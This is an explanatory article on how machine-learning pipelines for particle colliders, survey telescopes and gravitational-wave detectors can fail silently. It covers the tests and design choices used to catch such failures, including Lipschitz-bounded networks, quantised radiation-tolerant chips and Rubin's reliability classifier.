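# Reliability of machine-learning pipelines that process scientific instrument data

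## What the pipelines do and how they fail without an error message

A data pipeline is the chain of programs that turns the raw output of a scientific instrument into measurements a scientist can use. Particle colliders, survey telescopes and gravitational-wave detectors need pipelines because they produce more data than people could look through, and a collider produces more than anyone could store. The programs correct for the instrument's quirks, work out what it recorded, set aside bad data and choose what to keep or report. For decades physicists and astronomers wrote most of these steps by hand. In recent years, machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, has taken over a growing share of them.

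When a pipeline stops with an error message, somebody restarts it. A pipeline can also fail silently, running at normal speed and producing plausible output while making wrong scientific decisions. A silent failure can last a long time because nothing prompts anyone to look for it.

### One measurement, from sensor to alert

When a star explodes in a distant galaxy, some of its light may reach the camera of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile. *The LSST Science Pipelines Software* (AlSayyad, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) describes what the observatory's software does next.

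Processing begins with calibration. A raw image records the sky along with effects of the electronics, such as current that flows in the sensor even in the dark or signal that leaks from one amplifier into its neighbour. The software removes these effects using calibration files from earlier test exposures. It then matches bright stars in the image to a reference catalogue to determine where the detector was pointing and how much light a given pixel value represents.

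The next step is reconstruction, in which the pipeline infers objects from pixel values. It takes a template, a stack of earlier images of the same patch of sky, matches its sharpness to that of the new image, and subtracts it from the new image. Anything unchanged cancels out. The supernova remains as a bright spot, and the pipeline records every spot far enough above the noise.

Many of those spots are junk, so the pipeline drops spots whose central pixels are all saturated, spots that coincide with the predicted position of a known satellite, and trails that imply motion of more than ten degrees a day. These checks don't alter the image. A trained model then takes three small cut-outs around each remaining spot (new image, template and difference) and returns a reliability score from 0 to 1. A higher score means the spot is more likely to be a real object.

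The last steps are selection and alert. The software links the spot to earlier detections at the same position, and it can drop an unmatched spot that has a low score. It sends out an alert packet for each remaining spot, with the measurement, up to twelve months of history and the cut-outs.

Data from the other instruments goes through the same stages, but the work at each stage differs. At a collider, reconstruction means inferring particles from the signals they leave in the detector's layers. In a gravitational-wave search, it means finding a known pattern in a noisy record of distances.

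Machine learning does three jobs along this chain. First, it helps the pipeline adapt to the instrument. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (SMARTHEP Network, 2025) lists detector alignment and calibration among the tasks that trained models can now perform as the data arrive. Second, it assesses quality, as Rubin's reliability score does for single detections. Third, it sets priorities, such as which collisions to store at the collider and which astronomical objects should get time on a larger telescope.

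### Three installations

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, collides protons inside four large experiments, ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb. The usual figure of 40 million collisions a second is the machine's clock rate. Some of the slots stay empty, and SMARTHEP Network gives a rate of up to 30 million a second for Run 3, the data-taking period that began in 2022, with about a petabyte of data every second. A system called the trigger decides which events to keep as the data arrive. In ATLAS and CMS, its first stage runs on dedicated electronics and has a few microseconds for each decision. That is too short to read out the whole detector, so this stage uses coarse information about selected regions. It rejects about 99.75% of collisions, which leaves 75,000 a second if the starting rate is 30 million, or 100,000 if it is 40 million. A software stage then reads the full detector and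 makes the final choice. LHCb has removed its hardware stage and selects events in software, and ALICE now reads out its data continuously.

*The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Prompt Processing System* (Findeisen, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera with 189 detectors that produces 8 gigabytes every 39 seconds, or about 10 terabytes a night. To save time, the software starts loading the calibration files and templates for each field before the exposure begins, when a message arrives from the mountain at least 20 seconds ahead. Alerts should leave within one to two minutes of the shutter closing. Rubin Observatory issued about 800,000 alerts on its first public night, 24 February 2026, and eventually expects as many as seven million a night, while Findeisen and colleagues give a maximum of ten million. The alerts go to brokers, which are outside platforms that use machine learning to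 sort them and pass them on. Rubin's ten-year survey began on 30 June 2026, according to UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026).

LIGO in the United States, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan measure the tiny stretching of space caused by merging black holes or neutron stars. Several search programs run on their data at once. *GstLAL O4 Online Results* (Adhicary, Baral and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of them, GstLAL, during the network's fourth observing run, from May 2023 to November 2025. GstLAL compares the data with a large bank of precomputed signals, a method called matched filtering, so it has no trained neural network at its core. It uploaded a first candidate with a median delay of 15.8 seconds, and the first public notice typically went out after about 30 seconds. Over the run, 271 candidates received the label "significant"; experts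 then judged 254 of them plausible and 17 not. The detectors are now being upgraded. *Astronomy with gravitational waves*, from the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, gives mid-January 2027 as the target for the next run, which is planned to last six months.

### A crash and a silent failure compared

In the summer of 2025, during the last weeks of commissioning, Rubin's real-time system failed to process more than a quarter of the science images. Findeisen and colleagues trace most of that loss, 22% of all the images, to a copy of a database that fell out of date and blocked access to the data until somebody reset it by hand. Anyone who compared the number of images going in with the number of results coming out could see the loss. If the outdated copy had kept returning old records instead, the same fault might have produced a full set of results, some of them wrong, with no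 difference between the two counts.

The gravitational-wave run included one silent failure. GstLAL's live analysis classified S231123cg, a signal of 23 November 2023, as "terrestrial", meaning noise. Later analysis found it with high significance, and the network's catalogue now lists it as a real event. Adhicary and colleagues explain that the live search was not well tuned for signals of that type. The team's monitoring tests whether each job is running, responding and producing output, so a job can mislabel a real signal and still pass. GstLAL relies on matched filtering, which does not require machine learning. Silent failures are older than machine learning and can happen without it, although trained models add some new ways for them to occur.

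A pipeline can fail without an error message when its training data differ from the real data. A classifier returns a number for any input of the right size, even one unlike anything it learned from, and that number looks the same as a well-founded one. SMARTHEP Network warns that this mismatch, combined with the volume of particle collisions, can cause failures nobody foresaw. At 30 million collisions a second, an oddity that occurs once in a billion collisions turns up about twice a minute. In astronomy, Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* that most studies that classify exploding stars by their changing brightness use only simulated data, and so leave out the oddities of a live data stream.

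Drift is any change over time in the data that reach a model, whether it comes from the instrument, its surroundings or nature itself, and it can make a model that was accurate at first inaccurate. Mirrors age, and Rubin's yearly calibration software allows for changes in the primary mirror. The noise in a gravitational-wave detector varies from hour to hour. More satellites cross the sky than a few years ago, and each can leave a streak in an image. As the data change, a fixed threshold keeps a different mixture of events from the one its designers measured, and the change may be too gradual to notice on any single day.

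A pipeline's choices can also bias the data it later learns from. Few telescopes can take the spectra needed to classify the objects behind alerts, so software increasingly chooses the targets. In the Zwicky Transient Facility's survey of bright transients, one model picks the candidate, a robotic telescope observes it and another model classifies the spectrum. Rehemtulla and colleagues count more than 200 supernovae of one type that have gone through both models. If a team trains its next model on objects chosen by the current one, the new training set will lack any kind of object that the current model misses, and tests on data from the same source will not reveal the gap. Rehemtulla and colleagues urge care with selection biases in alert filters but do not measure this loop. GstLAL includes a small precaution against a similar loop. It estimates the properties of noise from the data as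 they accumulate, leaving out the times around signals that people have confirmed. A real signal that nobody recognises stays in the noise sample, where it can make similar signals seem slightly less significant.

Faults in hardware or configuration are the remaining source of failures, and the most ordinary. Some stop a job, as the stale database did, but others let it finish. For example, a camera can write a wrong value into an image file's header, which records time, filter and pointing. Rubin's software can correct such headers, because the error would otherwise affect later processing. AlSayyad and colleagues mention a subtler problem that can occur when somebody reruns the nightly linking of detections outside the live system. The rerun must process images in strict order of observation, or the program will load an object's history too early and lose part of it. Such a run can end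 normally and leave a catalogue in which some objects have incomplete histories.

### Counting the mistakes

Most selection steps compare a score or measured value with a threshold and keep the events above it. Suppose a telescope's software finds 100,000 bright spots in one night, of which 1,000 are real objects and 99,000 are artefacts.

| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
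| Artefacts | 495 | 98,505 | 99,000 |
| All spots | 1,395 | 98,605 | 100,000 |

Completeness, which particle physicists call efficiency, is the fraction of real objects that the pipeline keeps, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Purity is the fraction of kept spots that are real, here 900 out of 1,395, or 65%. The false-positive rate is the fraction of artefacts that get through, here 495 out of 99,000, or 0.5%. Purity and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly when artefacts far outnumber real objects. The classifier in the table labels 99.4% of all spots correctly. Rehemtulla and colleagues report accuracies above 99% for classifiers that do this job on real surveys, but the table shows that a classifier could be that accurate even if about a third of the spots it passed on to observers were artefacts.

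Raising the threshold increases purity but lowers completeness. A stricter cut might keep 700 real objects and 50 artefacts, giving 93% purity and 70% completeness. The better threshold depends on how the results will be used. Rehemtulla and colleagues want to prioritise purity where software automatically points scarce telescopes. Rubin leaves much of the choice to its users, who can apply their own cut on the reliability score.

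The table also shows why a silent failure is hard to notice. If the instrument drifts until the model discards 400 real objects instead of 100, completeness drops from 90% to 60%. But the team sees only that the number of kept spots has fallen from 1,395 to 1,095, which a cloudy hour could also explain. The 300 missing objects are in the "discarded" column, among almost 99,000 other spots.

Nobody knows the true totals for a working instrument, so purity and completeness have to be estimated against a substitute for the truth. Gravitational-wave searches also lack a countable set of artefacts. They set their thresholds on the false-alarm rate, which is how often noise alone would produce a candidate at least as convincing. GstLAL uploads the first candidate with a false-alarm rate below one per hour. During part of the run, the limit for labelling a candidate "significant" was about one per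 six months. The expert verdicts on the 271 significant candidates imply a purity of 94%. Adhicary and colleagues estimate completeness from the later catalogue. Of 86 strong candidates in the first part of the run, 76 (88%) had received a positive verdict at the time. This is probably an overestimate, because it leaves out signals that both the live search and the later one missed.

An average over all types of event can hide a failure on one type. The GstLAL team also tests its search by adding artificial signals to the live data. The search assigned 95.3% of the signals it recovered at high significance to the correct class of source, but nearly all of these signals represented pairs of black holes. Of 3,205 signals representing pairs of neutron stars, it classified 1,037 correctly and misclassified 2,130 as a neutron star with a black hole.

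### Which decisions a team can take again

A silent failure does less damage if the raw data still exist when somebody discovers it. Rubin keeps its raw images and reprocesses them about once a year, with settings that favour accuracy over speed. If a bad calibration spoils a month of alerts, the next data release can recover the objects. The gravitational-wave network also records its detector data and searches them again when there is more time. Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics' *LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Collaboration successfully wraps up its fourth Observing Run* (2025) reports that this second search found 128 significant events in the first part of the run, around 50% more than the network had announced live. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration, Virgo Collaboration and KAGRA Collaboration (2026) have released the data up to January 2025 in *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA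 through the Second Part*, so outside groups can run their own searches.

Reprocessing stored data cannot recover observations that were never made, though. Rehemtulla and colleagues describe a case in which software discovered a new supernova and requested an observation, and the Swift space telescope began observing it six minutes later. If the classifier had scored that object too low, astronomers could still have found it in the stored images a year later, but they would have had no Swift data from its first hours. Follow-up observations of merging neutron stars are likewise lost if the light fades before someone corrects a wrong label.

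The loss is more complete at the LHC, where the hardware trigger discards rejected collisions within microseconds and no later calibration or better model can recover them. Most of the evidence that a rejection was a mistake is lost too. Physicists cannot work out the trigger's completeness from the events it kept, which is one reason experiments also store a small random sample of collisions for reference. Software that compresses data before storage carries a milder version of this risk. ALICE calibrates its detector and reduces its data in the same real-time system, so a calibration error could end up in the only remaining record.

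A false positive in the first stage of a trigger uses some bandwidth, but the next stage can still reject it, whereas a false negative permanently loses the event. Thresholds at irreversible stages should therefore be as loose as storage and computing allow, and a team with limited time for testing would do well to spend most of it on those stages.

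## Building a model that tolerates changes in the instrument

A trigger's rejections are final, so a model that runs in one should not change many of its decisions when the detector changes slightly. The LHCb experiment uses networks designed for this in both stages of its software trigger. LHCb studies particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. A beauty particle typically flies about a centimetre before it decays, so the tracks of its decay products meet at a point some distance from the collision. The trigger combines tracks that meet at such a point into candidates, and a small neural network scores each one. The network's inputs include the candidate's displacement and the tracks' transverse momentum, their momentum at right angles to the beam.

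Alignment and calibration errors shift the model's inputs during data taking, and the simulated collisions used for training are also imperfect. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, 2021) describes the design LHCb adopted, which limits the effect of such errors by construction.

### Limiting how far the score can move

A network f turns a list of input values x into a score f(x). The design guarantees that

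|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

for any two sets of inputs x and x′. The right-hand side contains the distance between the inputs, which Kitouni and colleagues measure by adding up the absolute differences, input by input (the 1-norm). The number λ, the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest slope the score can have. Ordinary training sets no such limit, so two almost identical events can receive very different scores.

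Training enforces the limit λ by constraining the network's weights. A network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its incoming numbers by weights and passes the results through a fixed non-linear function. If each of two layers can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of 1.2, together they can stretch it by at most 1.44. A network with m layers therefore stays within λ if each layer stays within the m-th root of λ, which is about 1.26 for λ = 2 and three layers. During training, the program repeatedly adds up the absolute values of the weights leading out of each node. If the sum exceeds the layer's limit, the program scales those weights down to meet it. The finished network uses the scaled weights, so the bound holds for every possible input, including those unlike the training data.

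The non-linear function must not enlarge differences between inputs either. The most common choice, which sets negative numbers to zero, meets this condition but flattens the response so much that a network under these limits cannot reproduce the absolute value of its input. Kitouni and colleagues instead sort the numbers within each layer, which leaves their sizes unchanged.

A second addition makes the score monotonic in chosen inputs, meaning that it never falls when one of them rises and the others stay fixed. If g is a network with the bound λ, its slope in any input lies between −λ and λ. The final score is

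f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ xᵢ

where the sum runs over the chosen inputs. The extra term adds λ to the slope in each of them, so that slope now lies between 0 and 2λ. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain why this needs the 1-norm. With ordinary straight-line distance, the limits on different inputs depend on one another, and the network could not have a slope near zero in two chosen inputs at once.

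The designer still has to choose λ. Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, first rescaled the inputs to similar ranges and clipped values more than five standard deviations from the mean. They then tried a range of values for λ and chose 1.75 for two-track candidates and 2.0 for three-track candidates. With these values, the networks still found the simulated decays well, and an input error no larger than the detector's resolution could not change the score significantly.

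### Keeping the particles that live longest

LHCb wanted a monotonic score because an ordinary network, trained on the simulation to make as many correct decisions as possible, learns to reject the most displaced candidates. Few beauty or charm particles live longer than about ten picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so a very large displacement more often comes from background, such as a particle that struck detector material.

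Kitouni and colleagues demonstrated this on a simplified version of the trigger with only two inputs, so they could plot the decision for every combination. The unconstrained network rejected candidates with large displacement and low momentum, and its completeness fell as the particle's lifetime increased. The constrained network kept these candidates, and its completeness was nearly uniform above a few picoseconds. Averaged over all lifetimes, however, its completeness was a few percent lower than the unconstrained network's.

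The unconstrained network was therefore better on the usual measure. Physicists prefer the constrained network because the longest-lived particles are often the most useful to study, and because some proposed explanations of dark matter predict new particles that live even longer, not all of which can be included in a training sample. A monotonic set of decision trees also kept the long-lived particles, but its jagged decision boundary could make completeness jump between neighbouring values of momentum, which complicates later measurements. The constrained network ran four times faster than the decision trees that LHCb had planned to use.

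The monotonicity guarantee applies only to the inputs chosen for it, and lifetime is not one of them. In *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) tested the second-stage network on a simulated decay left out of the training data. It kept more of the highly displaced candidates than an unconstrained network of the same size, but the fraction it kept still fell at the very highest displacements. Only four of its nine inputs were monotonic, and the other five can look more like background when the displacement is large.

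*Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026) found that more collisions per beam crossing make this worse. Each crossing now produces an average of 5.3 visible collisions in LHCb, up from 1.1 in earlier runs. The software therefore more often attaches a track from one collision to a candidate from another, which creates false candidates with long apparent lifetimes. A network trained on these can learn to penalise long lifetimes through the inputs for which its response is allowed to decrease. In one simulated decay, the completeness of the two-track network fell by about 2.5 percentage points for each picosecond of lifetime above four.

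Their remedy is to penalize the model during training for any unwanted dependence of its score on lifetime. The better of two versions reduced the loss to 1.1 points per picosecond for two tracks, and from 2.2 points to 0.7 for three tracks, the latter with an uncertainty of about 0.6. The other version also flattened the curve, but partly by lowering completeness at intermediate lifetimes. A penalty gives no mathematical guarantee, but it acts directly on the quantity physicists care about, while a constraint on the inputs can only do so approximately.

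### From a bounded score to completeness

Suppose that λ = 1 and a misalignment shifts one input by 0.05. The score of any event then moves by at most 0.05. If the density of events near the threshold is 0.2 of all events per unit of score, a strip 0.05 wide contains 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of all events. If the shift pushes all scores in the same direction, up to about 1% of events can cross the threshold.

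These effects can be larger in a real network. The slope in a monotonic input can reach 2λ, so the score could move by 0.10 and 2% of events could cross the threshold. Shifts in different inputs also add up. If four ordinary inputs each shift by 0.05, the score can move by 0.20, enough for 4% of events to cross.

The bound limits how far scores move, but not how many events lie near the threshold, which also affects how many are lost. If 60% of the events from a rare decay score less than 0.05 above the threshold, the first shift in the example could remove all of them while hardly changing the total number of events kept. A small λ does not prevent this by itself. Kitouni and colleagues point out that dividing a network's score by its Lipschitz constant produces a network with a constant of 1 and the same decision boundary. The scores then move less, but they also lie closer together by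 the same factor, so the same events change sides. To work out from the bound how much completeness could change, a team also has to measure how the scores of each type of event are distributed near the threshold, for example with injection tests.

The guarantee is not useful for large shifts. In the example, an input error of 1 allows the score to move by 1, and a fifth of all events could then be classified differently. In *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) measured the actual effect on two networks that identify electrons and their heavier relatives, muons. They distorted the simulated detector and compared each network with an otherwise identical one whose bound was too loose to matter.

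The two versions performed equally well on an undistorted detector, and small distortions barely affected either. A gap appeared only under distortions far larger than LHCb expects. When the team moved two muon stations 20 millimetres in opposite directions, the constrained network still identified 83% of muons, against 75% for the unconstrained one. With electron showers 30% wider than normal, the figures were 81% and 76%. The older method, which cuts on a single measure of how well a track matches the muon hits, had already dropped from 75% to 49% at a displacement of 10 millimetres. Most of the extra robustness to moderate changes therefore seems to come from combining several inputs, with the Lipschitz bound adding some protection in extreme cases.

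The constraint adds almost no computing. The muon and electron networks have about 500 parameters each and together take 1.3% of the processing time in the trigger's first stage. A tighter bound would protect against larger distortions, but the networks would then separate particles less well under normal conditions, so the team did not tighten it. The networks already run in the live trigger, but all these figures come from simulation.

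### Rounding a network to fit on a chip

Some models have to run inside the detector because it produces too much raw data to send out. CMS is preparing a new calorimeter, a detector that measures particles' energy, for the upgraded collider. The design includes more than 20,000 ECON-T chips, which can use a neural network to compress the data for the trigger. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) describes ECON-T as the first radiation-tolerant digital chip to run machine learning directly at a particle detector.

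In *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications*, Baldi, Campos and colleagues describe a network that must accept new data 40 million times a second, finish within 25 nanoseconds and fit into four square millimetres. It therefore has only two layers and about 2,000 weights. Each weight has 6 bits, which allow 64 different values, whereas an ordinary computer would typically use 32 bits.

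Rounding weights to so few values, or quantisation, does less harm if the program already rounds during training, so that the weights can adjust to it. The SMARTHEP Network reports only a small loss of performance from this and related methods of shrinking a model. Using fewer bits can even make a network steadier. Baldi and colleagues trained versions of the ECON-T network with between 2 and 8 bits per weight and examined how the training error rose as they moved the weights away from their best values. The error surface was jagged at 2 bits and fairly smooth at 4 and 6. At 8 bits it had a sharp, narrow minimum, which suggests that small disturbances could reduce accuracy more. They also tried penalising steep responses to the inputs during training. This has a similar aim to the Lipschitz bound, but it discourages steep responses without ruling them out.

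Physicists work out which collisions a chip keeps by running simulated ones through a software copy of it. If the copy rounds a number differently from the chip, their estimate of completeness can be wrong without any error message. hls4ml, the tool that converts trained networks into circuits for CMS, avoids this by also producing a program that reproduces the circuit's arithmetic bit for bit. CMS has added these programs to its main software framework, where physicists can run them on millions or billions of events and keep several versions of a model side by side.

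The manufactured chip needs its own test. *ML-HEQUPP* reports one for SmartPix, a chip with a two-layer network that filters data inside a pixel detector. Over 104 test patterns, 99.86% of the chip's outputs matched the simulation of the circuit. A single wrong pattern would lower the figure to 99.04%, so it presumably counts something smaller, such as single output bits. A team would want to find the cause of the remaining 0.14% before relying on the simulation.

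### Radiation and flipped bits

A fast particle that crosses a chip can leave enough charge to flip a stored bit. *Functional Verification for Endcap Concentrator ASICs in the High-Granularity Calorimeter Upgrade* (2024) gives an expected rate of up to 20 million high-energy hadrons per square centimetre per second where the ECON chips will operate, or up to 800,000 a second through four square millimetres. Very few of them will flip a bit. In ECON-T's network, the weights are the vulnerable part because intermediate results last only one clock cycle. A flipped weight stays wrong until it is rewritten, and in the meantime the chip continues to send plausible compressed data.

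The standard defence against bit flips is to store every bit three times and take a majority vote. *A reconfigurable neural network ASIC for detector front-end data compression* (2021) describes how ECON-T does this. The circuit also writes the result of the vote back to all three copies, which corrects a single flip before a second one can change the majority. With triplication, 2,000 weights of 6 bits take up 36,000 stored bits instead of 12,000.

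A team could save space by protecting only the bits that matter. Baldi and colleagues used a tool called FKeras to measure how sensitive ECON-T models of different sizes are to a flip in each weight bit. Every bit was sensitive in a small, less accurate model, but only 6% were in a large, more accurate one. Triplicating 6% of the bits adds 12% to the storage, so the large model would need no more storage than the fully protected small one as long as it had no more than about 2.7 times as many bits. The large model also needs more circuitry for its arithmetic, so the better choice depends on the chip.

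A network's sensitivity to a flip in each bit has to be measured, because the bit's position doesn't reliably predict it. In a 6-bit weight, a flip in the first bit changes the value by 32 steps and a flip in the last by one. But *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) cites an earlier study, PrioriFI, in which the leading bit was not the more sensitive one in a large fraction of the pairs compared, because later operations in the network can mask the bigger change. Testing every bit is practical for a network as small as ECON-T's, but larger ones need sampling. *TreeFI* (2026) groups stored values by how much a flip would change them, counts how often each group occurs and uses the groups to decide where to inject test faults.

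In other hardware, radiation can corrupt more than the weights. Many triggers use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reprogram, and some of these store the circuit layout in memory that radiation can alter. A flipped bit there can change the calculation itself, and a test that only disturbs weights would miss it. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) injected faults into both this configuration memory and the circuit's registers. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) leaves out the control logic, which puts operations in order, and assumes that the hardware protects it.

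Fault-aware training exposes a network to random faults while it learns, so that it depends less on any single bit. Bileska, Gerlach and colleagues tested it on simulated pixel-detector data in *Reconfigurable On-Chip AI for Particle Physics Detectors with Logic Neural Networks* (2026). They compared an ordinary quantised network with a logic network, which learns a circuit of simple gates such as AND and XOR and does no multiplication. The task was to sort tracks into three classes, so guessing would give a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 33%.

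| | No flips | 10% of input bits flipped | 10% flipped, after fault-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised network | 80% | 36% | 46% |
| Logic network | 81% | 47% | 72% |

Flipping a tenth of the input bits is a severe test, and it left the ordinary network performing close to chance. Part of the logic network's advantage probably comes from its input format, which spreads each value over 100 bits instead of 8, so one flip changes the value only slightly. Bileska and colleagues did not test flips inside either network.

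Ma and Bloom repair damaged weights while the network runs. They train it so that each row of weights lies close to a sum of at most 32 fixed cosine waves. A badly corrupted weight then stands out from the pattern, and the software replaces it with a value calculated from its neighbours. In simulations on six data sets, this method combined with fault-aware training roughly doubled the time a network could run after loading clean weights before its error rose by 5%. A standard error-correcting code extended that time by a factor of only 1.62, because it can correct just one flipped bit in each block of memory and a third of the simulated particle strikes flipped several adjacent bits. Ma and Bloom's method suits ordinary processors without special protection, such as those on small satellites, but it still needs testing under real radiation.

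### Leaving room for a new model

Radiation also damages the sensors, which slowly changes the data that reach the chip. According to Bileska and colleagues, earlier work on the same pixel detector found that this drift substantially reduces a classifier's accuracy and that retraining restores most of it. A chip inside the detector can use a retrained model only if its designers left part of it changeable.

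A quantised network is easy to update because its weights can sit in rewritable registers, but a logic network is small because its circuit is fixed. At about 80% accuracy, Bileska and colleagues' logic network needed 14,418 basic circuit elements and the quantised one 275,815, or 19 times as many. Neither count includes the circuitry that prepares the inputs. Making every gate changeable increased the logic network's size about 17-fold, which would make it nearly as large as the quantised one. A version with three changeable layers reached 99% of the fully retrained accuracy at 37% of the size of the fully changeable network, or about six times the size of the fixed circuit.

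The team also tried to predict which gates would need to change by retraining at one level of radiation damage and using the result to choose gates for another. This worked no better than making whole layers changeable without any knowledge of the damage. The reported sizes are estimates from FPGA design software. The team plans to produce a first chip that combines a logic network with a reprogrammable section in 2027.

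## Testing a classifier before it goes live

Before a classifier makes any decisions, its team has to find out which real objects it keeps, and a test set can give a misleading answer. The Rubin Observatory's first classifier for real images is a well-documented case. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (Acero-Cuellar, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) describes the observatory's first release of real data, 1,792 exposures from late 2024, and the network that gave each detection in them a reliability score. The exposures came from a nine-detector commissioning camera, a small stand-in for the full camera.

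### How Rubin trained its first network

The model is a small convolutional network, which responds to local patterns in images. It takes the template, new-image and difference cut-outs as input, each 51 × 51 pixels. The first layer slides 16 filters, each 5 × 5 pixels, across the stacked cut-outs and records how well each position matches each filter. The second and third layers do the same to the previous layer's output, with 32 and 64 filters, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. After each of these layers, the network keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. Two final layers reduce the result to 32 numbers and then to one, the reliability score. The team kept the network simple so that it could run on ordinary processors within the time limit for alerts.

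The team trained the network in two stages. The first used 89,066 real sources and as many artefacts from simulated survey images with extra artificial stars. The team then continued the training on 183,046 detections from the commissioning camera's images. To create examples of real sources, the software adds the blurred image of a point of light to a real exposure before subtracting the template, so the team knows that the resulting spot should get a high score.

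On a test set from the same camera, the network labelled 98.06% of detections correctly, with 97.87% purity and 98.27% completeness. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the team chose the final version of the network by its purity on the test set. It matters more that every "real" source in the test set was an injection, meaning an artificial source added to the images (Acero-Cuellar, Bianco and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of Machine-Learned Reliability Scoring for Image Differencing*).

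### Results on objects nobody had injected

The Data Preview 1 team also tried the network on real objects. Software matched 5,988 detections to Solar System objects with known orbits. Team members looked through more than 11,000 randomly chosen detections and labelled them by eye, which yielded 99 detections of transients (objects that appear and then fade, such as supernovae) and 316 of variable stars. With the threshold at 0.5, the results were:

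| Class | Detections | Kept | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar System objects | 5,988 | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| Transients | 99 | 73.7% | 26.3% |
| Variable stars | 316 | 3.5% | 96.5% |

An overall average would have hidden the result in the last row. The table's figures imply that the network kept about 5,683 of 6,403 detections (5,599 + 73 + 11), a pooled completeness of 89%. Variable stars make up only 5% of this sample, so even a perfect result on them would have raised the average by less than five points.

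Acero-Cuellar and colleagues attribute the failure to the injections. Technical constraints at the time prevented the team from injecting variable stars, so the network had no examples of them to learn from. Their later technical note adds that variable stars are harder to subtract. A variable star is present in both the template and the new image, so what remains after subtraction looks different from a new point of light on empty sky. The training data also contained no negative spots, which stars leave behind when they are dimmer than in the template, and the network scored all of these below 0.5. The lack of negative spots can't be the whole explanation, though. If half of the 316 detections were of dimmed stars, the network still rejected about 93% of the brightened ones.

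The order of the three classes fits this account. Asteroids usually cross empty sky, where they look much like injected point sources. Supernovae usually sit in galaxies, which complicates the subtraction, and the team had scattered the extra sources in the simulated stage of training without regard to galaxies. To address this, the team planned to train later models on a broader and more representative range of sources.

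Chance cannot explain the result for transients. If the 99 detections were independent, the standard error would be √(0.737 × 0.263 / 99), or 4.4 percentage points, and the 95% range would be about 64% to 81%. The true range is probably wider, because several cut-outs may show the same supernova, just as the 5,988 Solar System detections came from only 431 objects.

The human labels could be wrong too. Only one of the 35 volunteers labelled each detection, so there is no record of how often two people would have disagreed. Bright stars caused most of the artefacts in these images, and a badly subtracted star can resemble a variable one. But even if half of the 316 were really artefacts and the network was right to reject them, it would still have kept only 11 of the 158 genuine variable stars, or 7%.

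### Purity at the real mixture of sources

The test figures also need correcting for the number of artefacts in real data. The figures below are calculated from the published percentages. For every 1,000 real sources in the test, the network kept 983 and missed 17. Its purity of 97.87% means that it also kept about 21 artefacts. Those roughly 38 mistakes were 1.94% of the whole test, so the test contained about 2,000 items for every 1,000 real sources. Real sources and artefacts were therefore about equally common, and the false-positive rate was near 2.1%.

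The raw detections contained about nine artefacts for each real source. At that ratio, for every 1,000 real sources, the same network would accept 983 of them along with about 193 of the 9,000 artefacts. Purity would fall to 983 out of 1,176, or 84%. If the network accepted only 74% of the real sources, as it did with transients, purity would be 79%.

The scored catalogue could be somewhat purer than calculated, because the pipeline's simpler filters remove some artefacts and anyone can raise the threshold. But to reach 95% purity at 90% completeness with nine artefacts per real source, a classifier can let through only about 0.5% of artefacts, a quarter of the rate in the test.

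### Accuracy above 99%

Rehemtulla and colleagues write that separating real detections from artefacts could be called a "solved problem", given accuracies above 99%, although they still see demand for advances. The Zwicky Transient Facility's automatic supernova discoveries, which use such a classifier as one of their first steps, support this view.

High accuracy can hide low purity, and it can also hide the loss of a rare class. With nine artefacts per real source, 10,000 spots would include 1,000 real sources. If 5% of those were variable stars, as in Rubin's pooled sample, a classifier could lose all 50 of them, make no other mistake, and still be 99.5% accurate.

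The claim also rests mostly on established surveys. Rehemtulla and colleagues note that researchers typically spend considerable time building a large labelled training set and a new model for each survey. They recommend techniques for transferring a model from one survey to another, particularly in the early months, when few labels exist. Rubin was at that stage in late 2024. Its results are compatible with the high accuracies elsewhere, but they suggest that "solved" applies only to the kinds of source that a survey's labels cover well.

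In *The Large Array Survey Telescope—Pipeline*, Konno, Ofek and colleagues (2026) propose that surveys report completeness and purity together at each signal-to-noise ratio (a source's brightness divided by the noise level), which they complain most do not do. Their pipeline, for an array of small telescopes in Israel, uses fixed rules and no machine learning. They measured its completeness with injections and its purity by checking every candidate from real data that passed, so the purity figure already refers to the natural mixture. The pipeline finds about 80% of transients in a single visit, with a purity of at least 90% at signal-to-noise ratios of 7.5 or more. These figures are not comparable with Rubin's 98% because they come from a harder test.

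### Injecting every class of object

Injections are a sensible first test because the team knows the right answers and can make as many examples as it likes. The team adds artificial objects of known position and brightness to real images, runs the whole pipeline and counts how many it recovers. Rubin's team used injections to test the detection step in Data Preview 1. It placed some sources in galaxies, following the distribution of each galaxy's light, and others at random. The software found more than 95% of those with a signal-to-noise ratio above 6, and half of those at about 5.1. These figures don't measure the performance of the classifier, which runs after detection. A real object has to pass both steps, so if detection finds 99% of transients and the classifier keeps 74% of those, the pipeline recovers 73%.

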